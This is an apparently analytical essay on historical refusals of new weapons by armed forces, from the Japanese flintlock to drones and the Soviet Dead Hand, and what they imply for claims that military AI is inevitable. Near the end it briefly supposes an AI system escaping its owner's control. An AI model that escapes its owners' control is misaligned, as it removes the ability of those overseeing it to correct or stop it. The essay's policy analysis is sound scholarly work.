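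| Flintlocks, Japan | In use in Europe | No official reason known | Control of the lords; long peace | Shogunate | Not until the 19th century | Matchlock | About 200 years | Foreign warships |
| USS Wampanoag | 38-hour sea trial | Bulky machinery, high coal use, weak hull | Disputed: love of sail, or cost and peacetime duties | Naval board and navy secretary | No | Sailing ships with small engines | 14 years | Congress paid for steel ships |
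| Continuous-aim firing, US Navy | In use on British and American ships | Impossible, after a test on land | Officials' pride in their equipment | Two Washington bureaus | No | Older gunnery | 2 years | President Roosevelt |
| TDR-1 | In combat, mostly against stationary targets | Too slow; carriers busy elsewhere | Success of carrier aircraft | Admirals King and Nimitz | Yes, but Japan was losing | Carrier bombers | Permanent | Nothing; a similar drone failed in 1952 |
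| DASH | In service, with heavy losses | Losses and rushed development | The same, plus a better helicopter | US Navy | Soviet submarines, but no war | Crewed helicopter | Over 15 years | The Pioneer surveillance drone |
| Radiological weapons | Prototypes in three countries | Other weapons did the job better | The same, plus too few sponsors | Service chiefs and governments | Yes | Chemical and nuclear weapons | Still holds | Nothing |
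| X-45 | 64 flights, none against real defences | A new bomber instead | No urgent need; immature technology | Rumsfeld's department, with Air Force support | Not urgently | F-22 and F-35 | 20 years | Stronger enemy defences; readier aircraft |
| Carrier strike drone | Carrier landings, no attack test | Other drones were cheaper or quicker to get | No agreed purpose; tight money | Pentagon and Congress | Increasingly | F-35 and Super Hornet | From 2016 | A tanker took its place |
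| TASM | 12 years in service, never in combat | Doubts about hitting the right ship | End of the Soviet naval threat | US Navy | No longer | Harpoon and carrier aircraft | Over 20 years | A missile meant to recognise its target |
| LOCAAS | Five successful flights | Risk of hitting the wrong target | The same | Pentagon leaders | Not clearly | Not clear | Since about 2005 | Nothing |
| Automatic Dead Hand | Parts tested | Risk of accidental war | The same, on thin evidence | Marshal Akhromeev | Yes, the United States | A crew in a bunker | Since about 1984, apparently | Nothing known |
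| AI planning tools, one US Army brigade | One exercise | Poor grasp of three-dimensional space | Too recent | Brigade staff | Yes, China | Human planners | Since April 2026 | Undecided |

For most of these cases, historians favour an explanation based on the weapon's usefulness, cost or reliability. Only the flintlock and continuous-aim firing clearly fit the popular picture of a force rejecting something better for reasons unrelated to fighting, and even then, Japan had no enemy to fight when it declined the flintlock. Proof that a weapon worked did not guarantee its quick adoption. Both were in everyday use abroad, yet the US Navy resisted continuous-aim firing for two years and Japan declined the flintlock for two centuries.

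Several refusals since the 1980s involve doubts about a machine's judgement, which hardly arose with muskets and steam engines. Captain McCabe, the former patrol pilot, told Grant that naval officers would reject an armed drone that could lose contact with its operator. Yet they already fire many weapons that nobody can call back. Grant suggests they accept these because a person has chosen the target and the weapon will attack nothing else.

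### Weapons without defenders

A weapon without committed supporters in the operating forces seems likely to be cut in the first budget fight. Officers controlled DASH for about two years and then moved on, and by 1953 only the Chemical Corps still wanted radiological weapons. The Pioneer had much the same problem, although Admiral David Jeremiah, who chaired the Pentagon's requirements council in 1993, thought such drones could be decisive in battle. Grant reports that in 2002 the Navy took the Pioneer off the few ships that carried it, with no replacement ready, and the Marines used it instead.

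The case of the Mamluk handgun is evidence against this pattern. Elite horsemen killed the gunmen's commander, but within months a governor was training a new unit because the state needed guns, regardless of who carried them.

Cause and effect may also be reversed. A service that buys a weapon in quantity creates commands and careers around it, so a poor weapon will have few defenders simply because nobody bought many. Funding is another possible explanation. Grant found that when a drone programme's funding vanished or fell sharply for more than a year, its requirements always changed as well, although Rosen had thought that budgets had little influence on innovation. To separate these explanations, a historian would have to count the defenders a weapon had before the service decided whether to buy it.

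### Good-enough substitutes

Many of these weapons faced hostile officers, but nearly all had a satisfactory alternative. In 1944 the Navy's carrier bombers were winning the war without the TDR-1, and British scientists thought radioactive dust could do nothing that poison gas could not.

Grant describes a case with less hostility. The Navy was slow to adopt the Triton, a large surveillance drone, because patrol officers saw no gap to fill while their crewed P-3 Orions were flying. Upgrades for the P-3 also competed with the drone for money. But in 2013 an admiral said that the Navy had bought fewer of the P-3's crewed successors because it planned to buy Tritons.

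A service can also tolerate a system's flaws when it needs a stopgap. The early Pioneer drone had 363 mishaps per 100,000 flying hours, at least 14 times the usual acceptable rate, but the Navy kept it because its ships needed more surveillance.

But DASH's second job does not fit the pattern. Off Vietnam, the drones spotted shellfire on flights that would have endangered an aircrew. The Navy had no equally safe substitute, but it still put them in storage. The old gunnery method also fits poorly, since it hit about once in eighty shots. However, the Navy had just won a war with it, and the Bureau of Ordnance evidently thought it good enough.

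The table is not a proper test of this pattern, because almost every row lists a substitute. Armed forces usually have some way of doing a job before a new weapon arrives, whether they adopt the weapon or decline it. The quality of the substitute matters more than its existence, and the service itself usually judges that quality.

### Rivals and long refusals

Japan had no foreign enemy for two centuries and ignored the flintlock during that time, while the Mamluks, who were fighting the Ottomans, fielded handguns within five years. The US Air Force returned to unmanned combat jets after it began to worry about war in the Indo-Pacific.

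Continuous-aim firing is the exception. The US Navy refused it for only two years, even though the United States expected no naval war in 1902. The refusal was short because British gunnery scores had embarrassed the Navy, so a rival can sometimes shorten a refusal without posing a threat.

The Soviet refusal to fully automate the Dead Hand has apparently held for some forty years, even though the Soviet Union faced a nuclear-armed rival. The United States could not easily exploit that refusal, because a crew in a bunker could retaliate almost as well as a machine. A rival's actions also have no effect unless the other side knows about them. American officials did not know about the Soviet radiological tests, so the tests could not help the Chemical Corps.

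Rivalry leads a force to give up its refusal sooner mainly when the force can see that it is worse off without the weapon. Historians often know that a force saw this only from what happened later, so using the same outcome to prove the pattern is circular.

### Outsiders and defeats

President Roosevelt ended the gunnery dispute, and Congress paid for the steel ships that returned the Navy to steam power. But powerful civilians could not get the carrier strike drone they wanted. Grant concludes from his ten cases that civilian leaders no longer have as much influence over the services as older theories assume.

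Outsiders can also push for the wrong thing. General Fogleman, the former Air Force chief of staff, told Grant that there was little strategic thinking during much of the war on terrorism. On this view, Gates's demand for more surveillance drones served the wars then under way at the expense of later ones. Gates could answer that soldiers were already dying.

The table contains almost no evidence that defeat leads armed forces to adopt weapons they had refused. In no row did a force lose a war because it lacked a weapon it had refused, and then adopt that weapon. The Mamluks had accepted guns before they lost, and Perry's squadron frightened Japan without fighting it.

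### The machine gun before 1914

Two weapons that armed forces eventually adopted on a huge scale help test these patterns. One is the machine gun. The British Army had two per battalion in 1899 and still had two in 1914. *The Development of Machine Gun Doctrine During the First World War* (Kenny, 2017) sets out the long argument about why.

John Ellis, who wrote a social history of the machine gun, blamed class-conscious officers who thought of war as a chivalrous pursuit. The official historian, Sir James Edmonds, wrote that the School of Musketry asked for six guns per battalion in 1909 and that the army refused for financial reasons. The historian Dominick Graham rejected this explanation because a War Office finance official had offered the army's chief more guns and the chief had turned him down.

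Graham's evidence suggests that the generals refused mainly for tactical reasons. They expected infantry to win by closing with the enemy. In 1910 Brigadier General Launcelot Kiggell argued that the bayonet, or the enemy's fear of it, really decided battles.

Doubts about the machine gun also had some basis in experience. Machine guns often jammed in the Boer War of 1899–1902, and at the Modder River the Boers destroyed the Scots Guards' guns in less than five minutes. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Japanese infantry successfully stormed Russian trenches, so many European officers took the war, which now looks like a clear warning, as proof that a determined attack could succeed.

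The army found a substitute as well. Major N. R. McMahon, who had wanted the six guns, trained riflemen to fire 15 aimed shots a minute.

Some officers were scornful. During one exercise, a cavalry lieutenant reported that his six machine guns had wiped out a brigade, and the brigade's commander made him give up his horse and walk back to barracks. Kenny concedes the commander may have meant that real cavalry would have charged the guns.

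By 1914, however, all the main combatants, Britain included, had machine guns on a similar scale, according to 1914-1918-online's *Machine Gun* (2015). Germany had adopted them late but grouped them more effectively, which created a myth that it had far more. Rivalry had therefore spread the weapon without making any army buy it in large numbers. While every army held back to about the same degree, none suffered for it. The war soon ended this restraint, and the Germans went from 3.5 machine guns per kilometre of front on the Marne in 1914 to 31.5 in 1918.

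### The intercontinental missile

The US Air Force gave the intercontinental ballistic missile a high priority only in March 1954, a delay that Builder blamed on pilots. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, several historians also accused the Air Force of moving too slowly. Gainor (2011) argues in *The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile* that these historians judged the Air Force's earlier decisions in light of Sputnik. He thinks the missile had a low priority before 1954 mainly because early atomic bombs were relatively weak and long-range rockets were very hard to build.

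The figures support his view. Germany's V-2 rocket carried a one-tonne warhead 320 kilometres. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force's first specification, for a project called MX-774, required a missile to carry a 5,000-pound atomic warhead 5,000 miles and land within a mile of the target. That was 25 times the V-2's range with more than twice the load.

Hydrogen bombs made the task easier because they were typically hundreds of times as powerful as the earlier bombs. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of the bomb's power. A missile carrying a bomb 200 times as powerful could therefore miss by nearly six miles instead of one and do about the same damage. Hydrogen bombs also became small enough for a rocket to carry.

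Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had directed American wartime research, shared the pilots' scepticism. According to Time's *A Decade of Deadly Birds* (1964), he said in December 1945 that he thought nobody in the world knew how to build such a missile. The National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile* attributes more of the delay to scarce funds and bureaucratic infighting, but it also describes the move from bombers to missiles as obvious only in retrospect.

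The timing supports Gainor's explanation, since the Air Force changed its priorities just as hydrogen bombs became practical. But the pilots may still bear some responsibility. The Air Force ended MX-774 in 1949 after three launches but went on developing winged missiles, which it considered a necessary stage before ballistic ones. One of them, the Snark, was operational for only four months in 1961. The preference for winged missiles may have reflected cautious engineering or an attachment to aircraft. Either way, the delay probably did little harm, because the first American and Soviet intercontinental missiles both flew in 1957.

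The missile case is also a reason not to rely too much on substitutes to explain refusals, because the Air Force built missiles even though it had a large bomber force. Officers had seen in 1945 that nobody could stop a V-2 after its launch, whereas defenders could stop a bomber in flight.

### Wanting a weapon too much

A military can also make the opposite mistake and put too much faith in a new weapon. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026) describes several that American officials oversold. In 1966 the Secretary of the Army told Congress that engineers had solved all the major problems of a proposed missile defence. The United States eventually opened one site and closed it within months.

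The Navy spent about $500 million over 15 years on a rail gun, which fires projectiles with electricity instead of explosives. The Navy gave up the project in 2021, partly because the barrels wore out quickly and ships could not supply enough power. An Air Force secretary suggested that the Airborne Laser, a converted Boeing 747, might rank with the atomic bomb and the microchip. The 747s would have had to circle slowly inside enemy airspace to shoot down missiles just after launch.

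Lin attributes such enthusiasm partly to some of the same contests over money that can kill a weapon. A programme manager wants the programme to survive and so has little reason to be candid about its faults. The manager may also sincerely believe the good news, because people tend to hold welcome evidence to a lower standard than unwelcome evidence. The American military's can-do spirit also makes doubters unpopular. The Navy made both mistakes with DASH, rushing it into service and then neglecting it.

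Officials may also expect a new weapon to give them a lasting lead. In 1971 the US defence secretary called missiles with several warheads the last area of American advantage in nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union soon built its own, which were larger and could carry more warheads, and both sides' land-based missiles became more vulnerable to a first strike.

Lin thinks people expect too much of a technology early on and too little of it later. In 1977 Congress's auditors criticised GPS because the armed forces had not formally established a need for it. At the start of the 1991 Gulf War, a portable GPS receiver weighed eight kilograms and was hard to use. Today nearly every American military vehicle and guided weapon depends on GPS.

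He finds the military's record with AI mixed. One program uses maintenance data to predict failures on more than 3,000 Air Force aircraft. But when testers changed the viewing angle and the number of missiles, an experimental algorithm for finding missiles was right about 25 percent of the time and assigned 90 percent confidence to its wrong answers. Such results date quickly, but they show why a system that does well in a demonstration may do badly in war.

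Lin chose his examples because they were hyped, much as the table's cases were chosen because a weapon was refused. Several of his quotations come from companies selling the weapons, and he concedes that outsiders cannot tell sincere optimism from a sales pitch. He makes a good case that American forces often overrate new weapons, but he does not estimate whether they overrate them more often than they underrate them.

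### Limits of the sample

Thirteen cases are too few to separate four patterns. If each pattern is a condition that a case either meets or does not, the four can combine in 16 ways, so at least three combinations have no case. The cases are also not independent, because nine are entirely American and six of those come from the US Navy. The same habits may therefore be appearing several times under different names.

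Every row describes some kind of refusal, so the table cannot show how often forces turn down useful weapons. Refusal would be normal if the thirteen cases came from 20 useful weapons, but rare if they came from 2,000.

Most research on military innovation has the opposite bias. Grant complains that it concentrates on large programmes that ended in adoption. Lin says that people hear little about innovations that turned out not to be worth the trouble. People more easily remember successes that once had critics, such as GPS, so sceptics can seem to have been wrong more often than they were.

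Hindsight also affects which weapons count as feasible. The Navy's decision to drop the rail gun now looks like an ordinary response to a technical failure, but if somebody builds a good one in 2050, historians may describe that decision as the refusal of a promising weapon.

Grant set out to explain why the services lacked the most capable drones even though the technology was mature, but found that some of it was less mature than he had assumed. He also had trouble getting documents, many of which were classified. Secrecy can make a refusal look firmer than it was, and may have done so with the X-45.

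### A fairer sample

A fair sample would start with weapons when they were proposed, before anyone knew how they would turn out. A researcher might list every weapon prototype that any of a dozen defence ministries paid for between 1950 and 1990, then pick cases at random. The list would include weapons that forces adopted and regretted, and weapons they refused without loss. It should cover rich and poor countries, and forces with and without dangerous neighbours.

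The researcher would judge feasibility from test reports that engineers wrote before the decision. Ideally, their readers would not know the outcome, though this would be difficult with a famous weapon.

Grant comes closest to this, because his ten programmes include both adoptions and rejections. But he warns against generalising much beyond the two American services he studied.

Comparing forces that considered the same weapon at the same time would also make it easier to see the effect of money, enemies and professional habits. For example, the United States and Japan both flew DASH, and before 1914 every major army had to decide how many machine guns to buy.

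Even a list of prototypes would leave out ideas that ministries rejected on paper. Those may well be the most common refusals of all.

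## What the record implies for the claim that advanced AI is inevitable

The thirteen cases can show whether refusal is possible and how long it lasts, but not how common it is. That is enough to test some versions of the claim that advanced AI is inevitable. The best versions are harder to test because they allow for many refusals along the way.

### Competition and completion

The political scientist Allan Dafoe set out the argument from competition in a 2015 article on technological determinism. Scholars mostly used the term to dismiss one another's work, and Dafoe wanted to recover what was sound in the idea. He calls his mechanism "military-economic adaptationism". States organise themselves and their technology in different ways, and some arrangements bring more wealth or military power than others. States with those arrangements conquer the others, outgrow them, or frighten them into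 copying. Eventually the survivors use much the same technology, although each may have been free to choose something else.

Even if a force refuses a good weapon out of vanity, competition will still favor the weapon's spread if a rival adopts it and gains by it. Dafoe also thinks that determinists and their critics may both be right, at different scales. Politics and habit may explain what one office does in one decade, while competition explains what most states do a century later. The US Navy's two-year refusal of continuous-aim firing is therefore consistent with his view.

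The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, proposes a broader "technological completion conjecture" that does not depend on armies. It holds that unless research more or less stops, people will eventually acquire "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He reasons that neglected technologies get easier to build as instruments and general knowledge improve for other reasons, until a tiny effort is enough to build something that nobody would pay for earlier. The intercontinental missile arrived roughly this way. The American military cancelled its first such project in the late 1940s, and a few years later hydrogen bombs made the same idea much more practical.

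Bostrom's conjecture would be false if some capability were physically possible but too hard to reach however long people tried, or if people could have developed something important but never did, even though research continued. Radiological weapons are not a counterexample, because three countries built prototypes. The conjecture is very hard to refute because Bostrom sets no deadline. He adds that having a capability does not mean anyone will use it, so even if he is right, an army could build the machine and never use it.

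Recent statements about AI drop many of these qualifications. The founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, argue in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) that people will end up with much the same technologies in much the same order whatever they choose. They point to simultaneous inventions, such as the method for smelting aluminium that Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found independently in 1886. They also point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, monuments and professional armies.

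Their argument about restraint is more relevant here. They think countries can give up a technology that has a good substitute, as nuclear power does in coal and gas. Nuclear weapons had no good substitute, so attempts to stop their spread largely failed. Since AI could in principle do any job, they expect any nation that refuses it to fall far behind.

Palantir, the software company that took on the Pentagon's Project Maven after Google dropped it, made a military version of the argument in a manifesto in April 2026. According to Al Majalla's *The philosopher king of Palantir*, the company treats AI weapons as certain and asks only who will build them and why. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*, quotes the company's warning that America's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates". He thinks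 Palantir was answering technology workers who object to military contracts.

Both companies stand to gain if people believe them, and the Mechanize essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers. The Cosmos Institute, a non-profit that works on AI and philosophy, objects that talk of inevitability excuses people who choose to speed up a harmful technology. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* argues that Mechanize ignores the chance that humanity will become better coordinated and able to steer. This is possible, but it would take much more cooperation than rival states have managed so far.

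*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) concludes that prominent disputes about AI's future are largely philosophical disagreements about how technology changes. If so, the history of weapons is a reasonable place to look for evidence.

### How missiles became accurate

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) that the steady improvement in long-range missiles' accuracy over decades was neither natural nor inevitable, even though it looks like an easy case for determinists.

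A country needs very accurate missiles to destroy enemy missiles in hardened silos, but not to threaten cities. Against a silo, halving the miss distance is about as effective as making the warhead eight times as powerful.

The US Air Force wanted to attack such targets, and Charles Stark Draper's laboratory at MIT wanted to build the most precise guidance instruments it could, so they supported each other. The Navy at first wanted submarine missiles that could survive an attack and then hit cities, and it cared more about reliability and staying on schedule than about accuracy. Aircraft builders used instruments based on the same physics, but they accepted an error of about a mile for each hour of flight and worked to make the instruments cheaper and more dependable.

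*Inventing Accuracy* calls the trend toward more accurate missiles an "institutionalized form of technological change". Engineers predicted better accuracy, the Air Force funded the work because it believed them, and the money helped the predictions come true. MacKenzie thinks outsiders overlook this because the office politics of nuclear weapons seem "intricate, devious, and boring", while a story about unstoppable technology is easy to remember.

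The outcome still gives determinists some support. After years of internal argument, the Navy's Trident II missile rivalled the Air Force's most accurate one, so two services with different aims ended up with similar accuracy. MacKenzie could reply that American nuclear strategy had changed in the meantime and that the Navy was competing with the Air Force for missions. Dafoe's point about scale probably settles most of this dispute. Competition pushed both services towards accuracy, while institutions decided how much to pay for it and when.

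MacKenzie's account of self-fulfilling predictions applies to AI. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen as saying that influential people's belief in determinism has real consequences. The Soviet radiological programme is a good example, because Moscow started it after learning of American interest that it probably overestimated. Some American officials thought radiological weapons were inevitable, but belief was not enough to get the weapons into service.

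### The three claims against the cases

The record barely weakens the claim that somebody will invent whatever can be invented. Nearly all the declined weapons existed in some form. Rival countries also sometimes developed the same kind of weapon at about the same time. American and German engineers both produced homing torpedoes in 1943, and the first American and Soviet intercontinental missiles both flew in 1957.

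Refusal had more effect on how good a weapon became, because a technology can remain poor if nobody buys enough of it. Japan's gunsmiths had few orders and improved their guns very little. The US Army's Chemical Corps never ran the large radiological test it had planned for 1953. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by the research group AI Impacts, reports a similar effect in nuclear power, where each doubling of capacity at first cut the cost of new plants by a constant fraction. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition slowed construction, so builders learned less. If each doubling cut costs by a fifth, stopping three doublings early would leave plants almost twice as expensive as they could have been.

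The strong version of the adoption claim, that every capable force soon adopts a useful weapon, is false. Continuous-aim firing and the flintlock refute it, although in most other cases the force had reasonable doubts about the weapon. The record mostly supports the weak version, that some force eventually adopts it. Britain used continuous-aim firing, European armies used flintlocks, and the US Air Force has now ordered unmanned combat jets. The main exceptions are radiological weapons and, if the usual account is right, the automatic Dead Hand. In both cases the governments could get nearly the same result another way, as Barnett and colleagues would predict.

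Nuclear weapons fit their theory less well. In an essay on Verfassungsblog, Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and says they abandoned most of them. Treaties and foreign pressure were a large part of the reason, so not all of these were internal refusals. Even so, many states did without the most powerful weapon in history, though some could rely on a nuclear-armed ally as a kind of substitute.

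The competition claim is that armed forces that refuse a weapon will either adopt it under pressure from rivals or be defeated by them. There is some evidence of adoption under pressure, as with the Mamluks' handguns and the machine gun in the First World War, but the thirteen cases include no clear example of defeat.

The record may make refusal look safer than it is, because major wars are rare. The US Navy relied on sail for fourteen years without having to fight a modern fleet. Dafoe's mechanism can work through fear as well as defeat, but in a long peace a force may have little reason to notice that it has fallen behind.

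### Five rivals over ten years

A weapon can spread even if no particular force is very likely to adopt it, because one adopter is enough to start. Suppose each of five rivals has a 10 percent chance of adopting a weapon in any year, and each decides independently. For none of them to adopt it within ten years, all five must decline it every year. That takes 50 refusals, each with a 90 percent chance, so the probability is 0.9 to the power 50, or about 0.5 percent. With only two rivals, it takes 20 refusals, and the probability is about 12 percent.

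This is a good argument for pessimism, but it depends on the rivals deciding independently, and armed forces often refuse a weapon for the same reason. Suppose the weapon is equally likely to be good or poor, and each rival has a 19 percent chance per year of adopting it if it is good and a 1 percent chance if it is poor. The average is still 10 percent. But if the weapon is poor, the chance that none of the five rivals adopts it in ten years is 0.99 to the power 50, or about 61 percent. If it is good, the chance is practically zero. The overall chance that nobody adopts it is about 30 percent, nearly sixty times as high as before.

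Radiological weapons probably belong in this second calculation. As far as anyone knows, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have gone about seventy years without fielding one. If each country decided independently, its chance of adopting them in any given year would have to be only about a third of one percent for all three to have an even chance of holding out this long. A shared reason seems more likely. All three had chemical and nuclear weapons that did the job better, and the British had seen much of the American research.

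A shared reason can also disappear for everyone at once. If five armies distrust the same kind of machine, one convincing performance in a war could change all their minds. The first adoption would probably also make the others more likely to follow, so the refusal could end quickly after that. This influence on later adopters does not affect the chance of getting through ten years without any adopter.

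Over longer periods, the result depends on whether rivals become more or less tempted to adopt the weapon. If five rivals each keep a 1 percent annual chance of adopting it, one of them will almost certainly do so eventually. If that chance halves every decade, perhaps because substitutes improve, there is about a 37 percent chance that none ever will. Bostrom's reasoning suggests that the chance of adoption would instead rise, since the weapon should become easier to build.

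### Maas's list of abandoned technologies

Maas's list of about 160 candidate cases is evidence that people can leave a technology alone, though he said many of the cases needed much more investigation. In England, investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. The physicist Edward Teller's planned bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended a ten-year effort to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. The DARPA example is not very encouraging, since AI advanced anyway.

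Maas argues that people underestimate how often such decisions happen. They remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop, while an unbuilt technology becomes a footnote or leaves no record. Those who hear of it may assume it never could have worked. The historian Thomas Misa, quoted in *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage*, similarly complains that people see only the results of past choices and assume there was no other path.

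Maas's later essay, *No True Scotland*, gives a physical example of this kind of forgetting. In the second century the Kushan people built wooden towers in what is now Peshawar that were taller than almost anything in Rome, but lightning burned them down. The essay also helps to answer Mechanize's argument about the Aztecs. If people count only societies with monuments and standing armies as civilisations, they will find that all civilisations had them.

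However, many of the cases on Maas's list may be ordinary failures. He accepts that governments dropped some technologies because they seemed unworkable, too expensive or redundant. He attributes other cases to infighting or political instability, and a few to real concern about risks, treaties or public opinion. He does not say how many cases fall into each group, though these proportions matter more than the total.

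Closer study has already weakened two of his examples. He lists a 250-year Tokugawa ban on firearms, but there was no such ban. The governments that abandoned radiological weapons thought they were losing very little. His point about forgetting is sound, but hardly anyone remembers the bad ideas that ministries sensibly rejected either, so the missing cases would not necessarily make restraint look more impressive.

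Maas is cautious about applying this history to AI. He thinks countries found it easier to hold back on their own when a technology needed long development with an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable along the way. It also helped if one institution controlled the work or the public disliked it. These conditions are absent or weaker for AI, which also lacks many of the features that let countries agree on bans. He concludes that people should be somewhat less pessimistic about restraint, but doesn't claim it would be easy or even desirable.

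### Refusing for one's own sake

A force's decision to decline a weapon for its own benefit does not show that it would decline one for the benefit of others. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for refusals of the second, rarer kind. It defines a resisted temptation as a case where someone might have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them.

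AI Impacts has investigated three cases, none of them military: geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to offset warming), nuclear power, and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists weapons only among the cases it has not investigated. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, but the benefits would be spread across the world, so it is unclear how much any one government or company would have gained. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation.

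Hardly any of the military refusals would meet the definition. The anti-ship Tomahawk comes closest, because American officers worried about hitting merchant ships. But they also worried about wasting expensive missiles, and sinking a neutral ship would have caused serious trouble for the United States. An accidental launch by the Dead Hand would have ruined the Soviet Union as well as its enemy. Moral objections to radiological weapons were real, but there is little evidence that they decided the matter. The other refusals were mostly due to concerns about cost, reliability, missions and careers. They are weak evidence that an armed force would give up a really effective weapon to protect other people.

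Whether self-interest would lead a country to refuse military AI depends on whom the AI endangers. If it makes wars more likely or kills more foreign civilians, much of the harm will fall on people who have no say in the decision. But if an AI system might escape its owner's control, the owner would be in danger too, and self-interest would be a sufficient reason to refuse it. The Soviet decision on the Dead Hand is the best precedent for such a refusal. Leaders would have to believe in the danger, though. AI Impacts groups risks that a decision-maker does not believe in with risks to other people, since neither gives him a selfish reason to stop.

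### How AI differs from earlier weapons

AI has many more uses than a torpedo or a drone. Ding and Dafoe argue that the most profound military changes have come from general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. Among the refusals, steam is the clearest example of such a technology. The US Navy could condemn the steamship Wampanoag and order its captains to use their sails, but it could not stop other navies and private shipbuilders from improving their engines. When it returned to steam in the 1880s, it bought plans from a British company.

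An armed force would struggle to refuse AI as a whole, because the technology may arrive in office software and maintenance systems before it reaches a weapon. It can refuse particular uses, as an Army brigade at Fort Polk did when it kept AI out of part of its planning. Such a refusal is easy to make, but also easy to reverse because the software is already in place.

AI companies also have civilian customers, so their work will go on even if armed forces lose interest. By contrast, when the American government stopped testing radiological weapons, nobody else had much reason to continue. AI Impacts expects companies to find it easier to profit from AI than from geoengineering or nuclear power. Competition also affects companies faster than armies, because a company can lose customers every month, while an army may go decades without a war. Dafoe's mechanism should therefore be stronger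 in the AI industry than it was in most of the military cases.

Software is cheap to copy. In the 1990s the US government classified strong encryption as a munition and tried to restrict it, but according to Barnett and colleagues the effort collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet. Copying a trained AI model also costs far less than training one. A poor state that got hold of a model would avoid much of the expense of developing it, whereas the Mamluks had to find metal for every gun. But the copy would not come with drones, trained staff or the computer chips needed to run it.

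Outsiders may also find it hard to tell who is refusing. AI Impacts points out that a nuclear plant under construction is easy to recognise, while a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. This makes a mutual refusal harder to trust. But secrecy can also weaken rivalry, as it did with the Soviet radiological tests.

Rapid improvement in AI may undermine the most common reasons for refusal, which were doubts about reliability and satisfaction with existing methods. An officer who rejected a television-guided drone in 1944 could be right for decades, while one who rejects a language model today may be wrong within a year. But rapid improvement also gives a cautious officer one good reason to wait, because a system bought now may soon be obsolete and a later one may be better.

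These differences generally make a lasting refusal of AI less likely than the older cases would suggest. AI Impacts also points out that restraint by most countries would not be enough if a single powerful AI system could endanger the whole world. Nuclear plants are different, because two are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so it helps if some countries build fewer. If one AI system could be that dangerous, the pessimist's case would need only the weak version of the adoption claim, that somebody will eventually adopt the technology.

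### Developing, fielding and delegating

People who call AI inevitable may mean that somebody will develop it, that armed forces will field it, or that commanders will let it make decisions. The history of declined weapons is much more relevant to some of these claims than to others.

The record offers little evidence about whether anyone will stop developing advanced AI. Armed forces usually paid for a weapon's development and lost interest later. Exceptions include Britain's decision in 1953 not to work on radiological weapons and the US Navy's rejection of Zworykin's flying missile in 1937, though that rejection lasted only three years. For AI, private companies make many of the development decisions, and their reasons to continue differ from those of armed forces.

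Most of the cases are about fielding, and they give reason not to assume that a military will use AI as soon as it works. A service may lack officers who want it, or may already have something good enough. Past delays ranged from two years to two centuries. Delays with AI will probably be shorter, for the reasons above, but even a few years could give testers time to find faults.

The evidence on delegating decisions to machines is the most encouraging for people who want limits on military AI, but it is limited. The Pentagon refused LOCAAS, and the Soviet leadership apparently refused the automatic Dead Hand. The US Navy bought the anti-ship Tomahawk but was reluctant to fire it. But many militaries have accepted autonomous defences such as Phalanx, because some attacks arrive too fast for a crew to respond.

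The most likely explanation is that forces keep people in charge when doing so barely reduces their military effectiveness. A Soviet crew could retaliate almost as effectively as a machine, and a fibre-optic cable lets a Ukrainian pilot control a drone despite jamming. If AI makes attacks so fast that a commander has seconds to respond instead of minutes, leaving the decision to a person will reduce effectiveness much more.

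A force can also delegate decisions gradually without ever choosing to. In the war with Iran, AI reportedly allowed American staff to process more than fifty times as many targets a day. If the same people had to check every target, they would have less than a fiftieth of the time for each one. The rules might still require a person to decide, but that person would have little chance to disagree with the AI's output.
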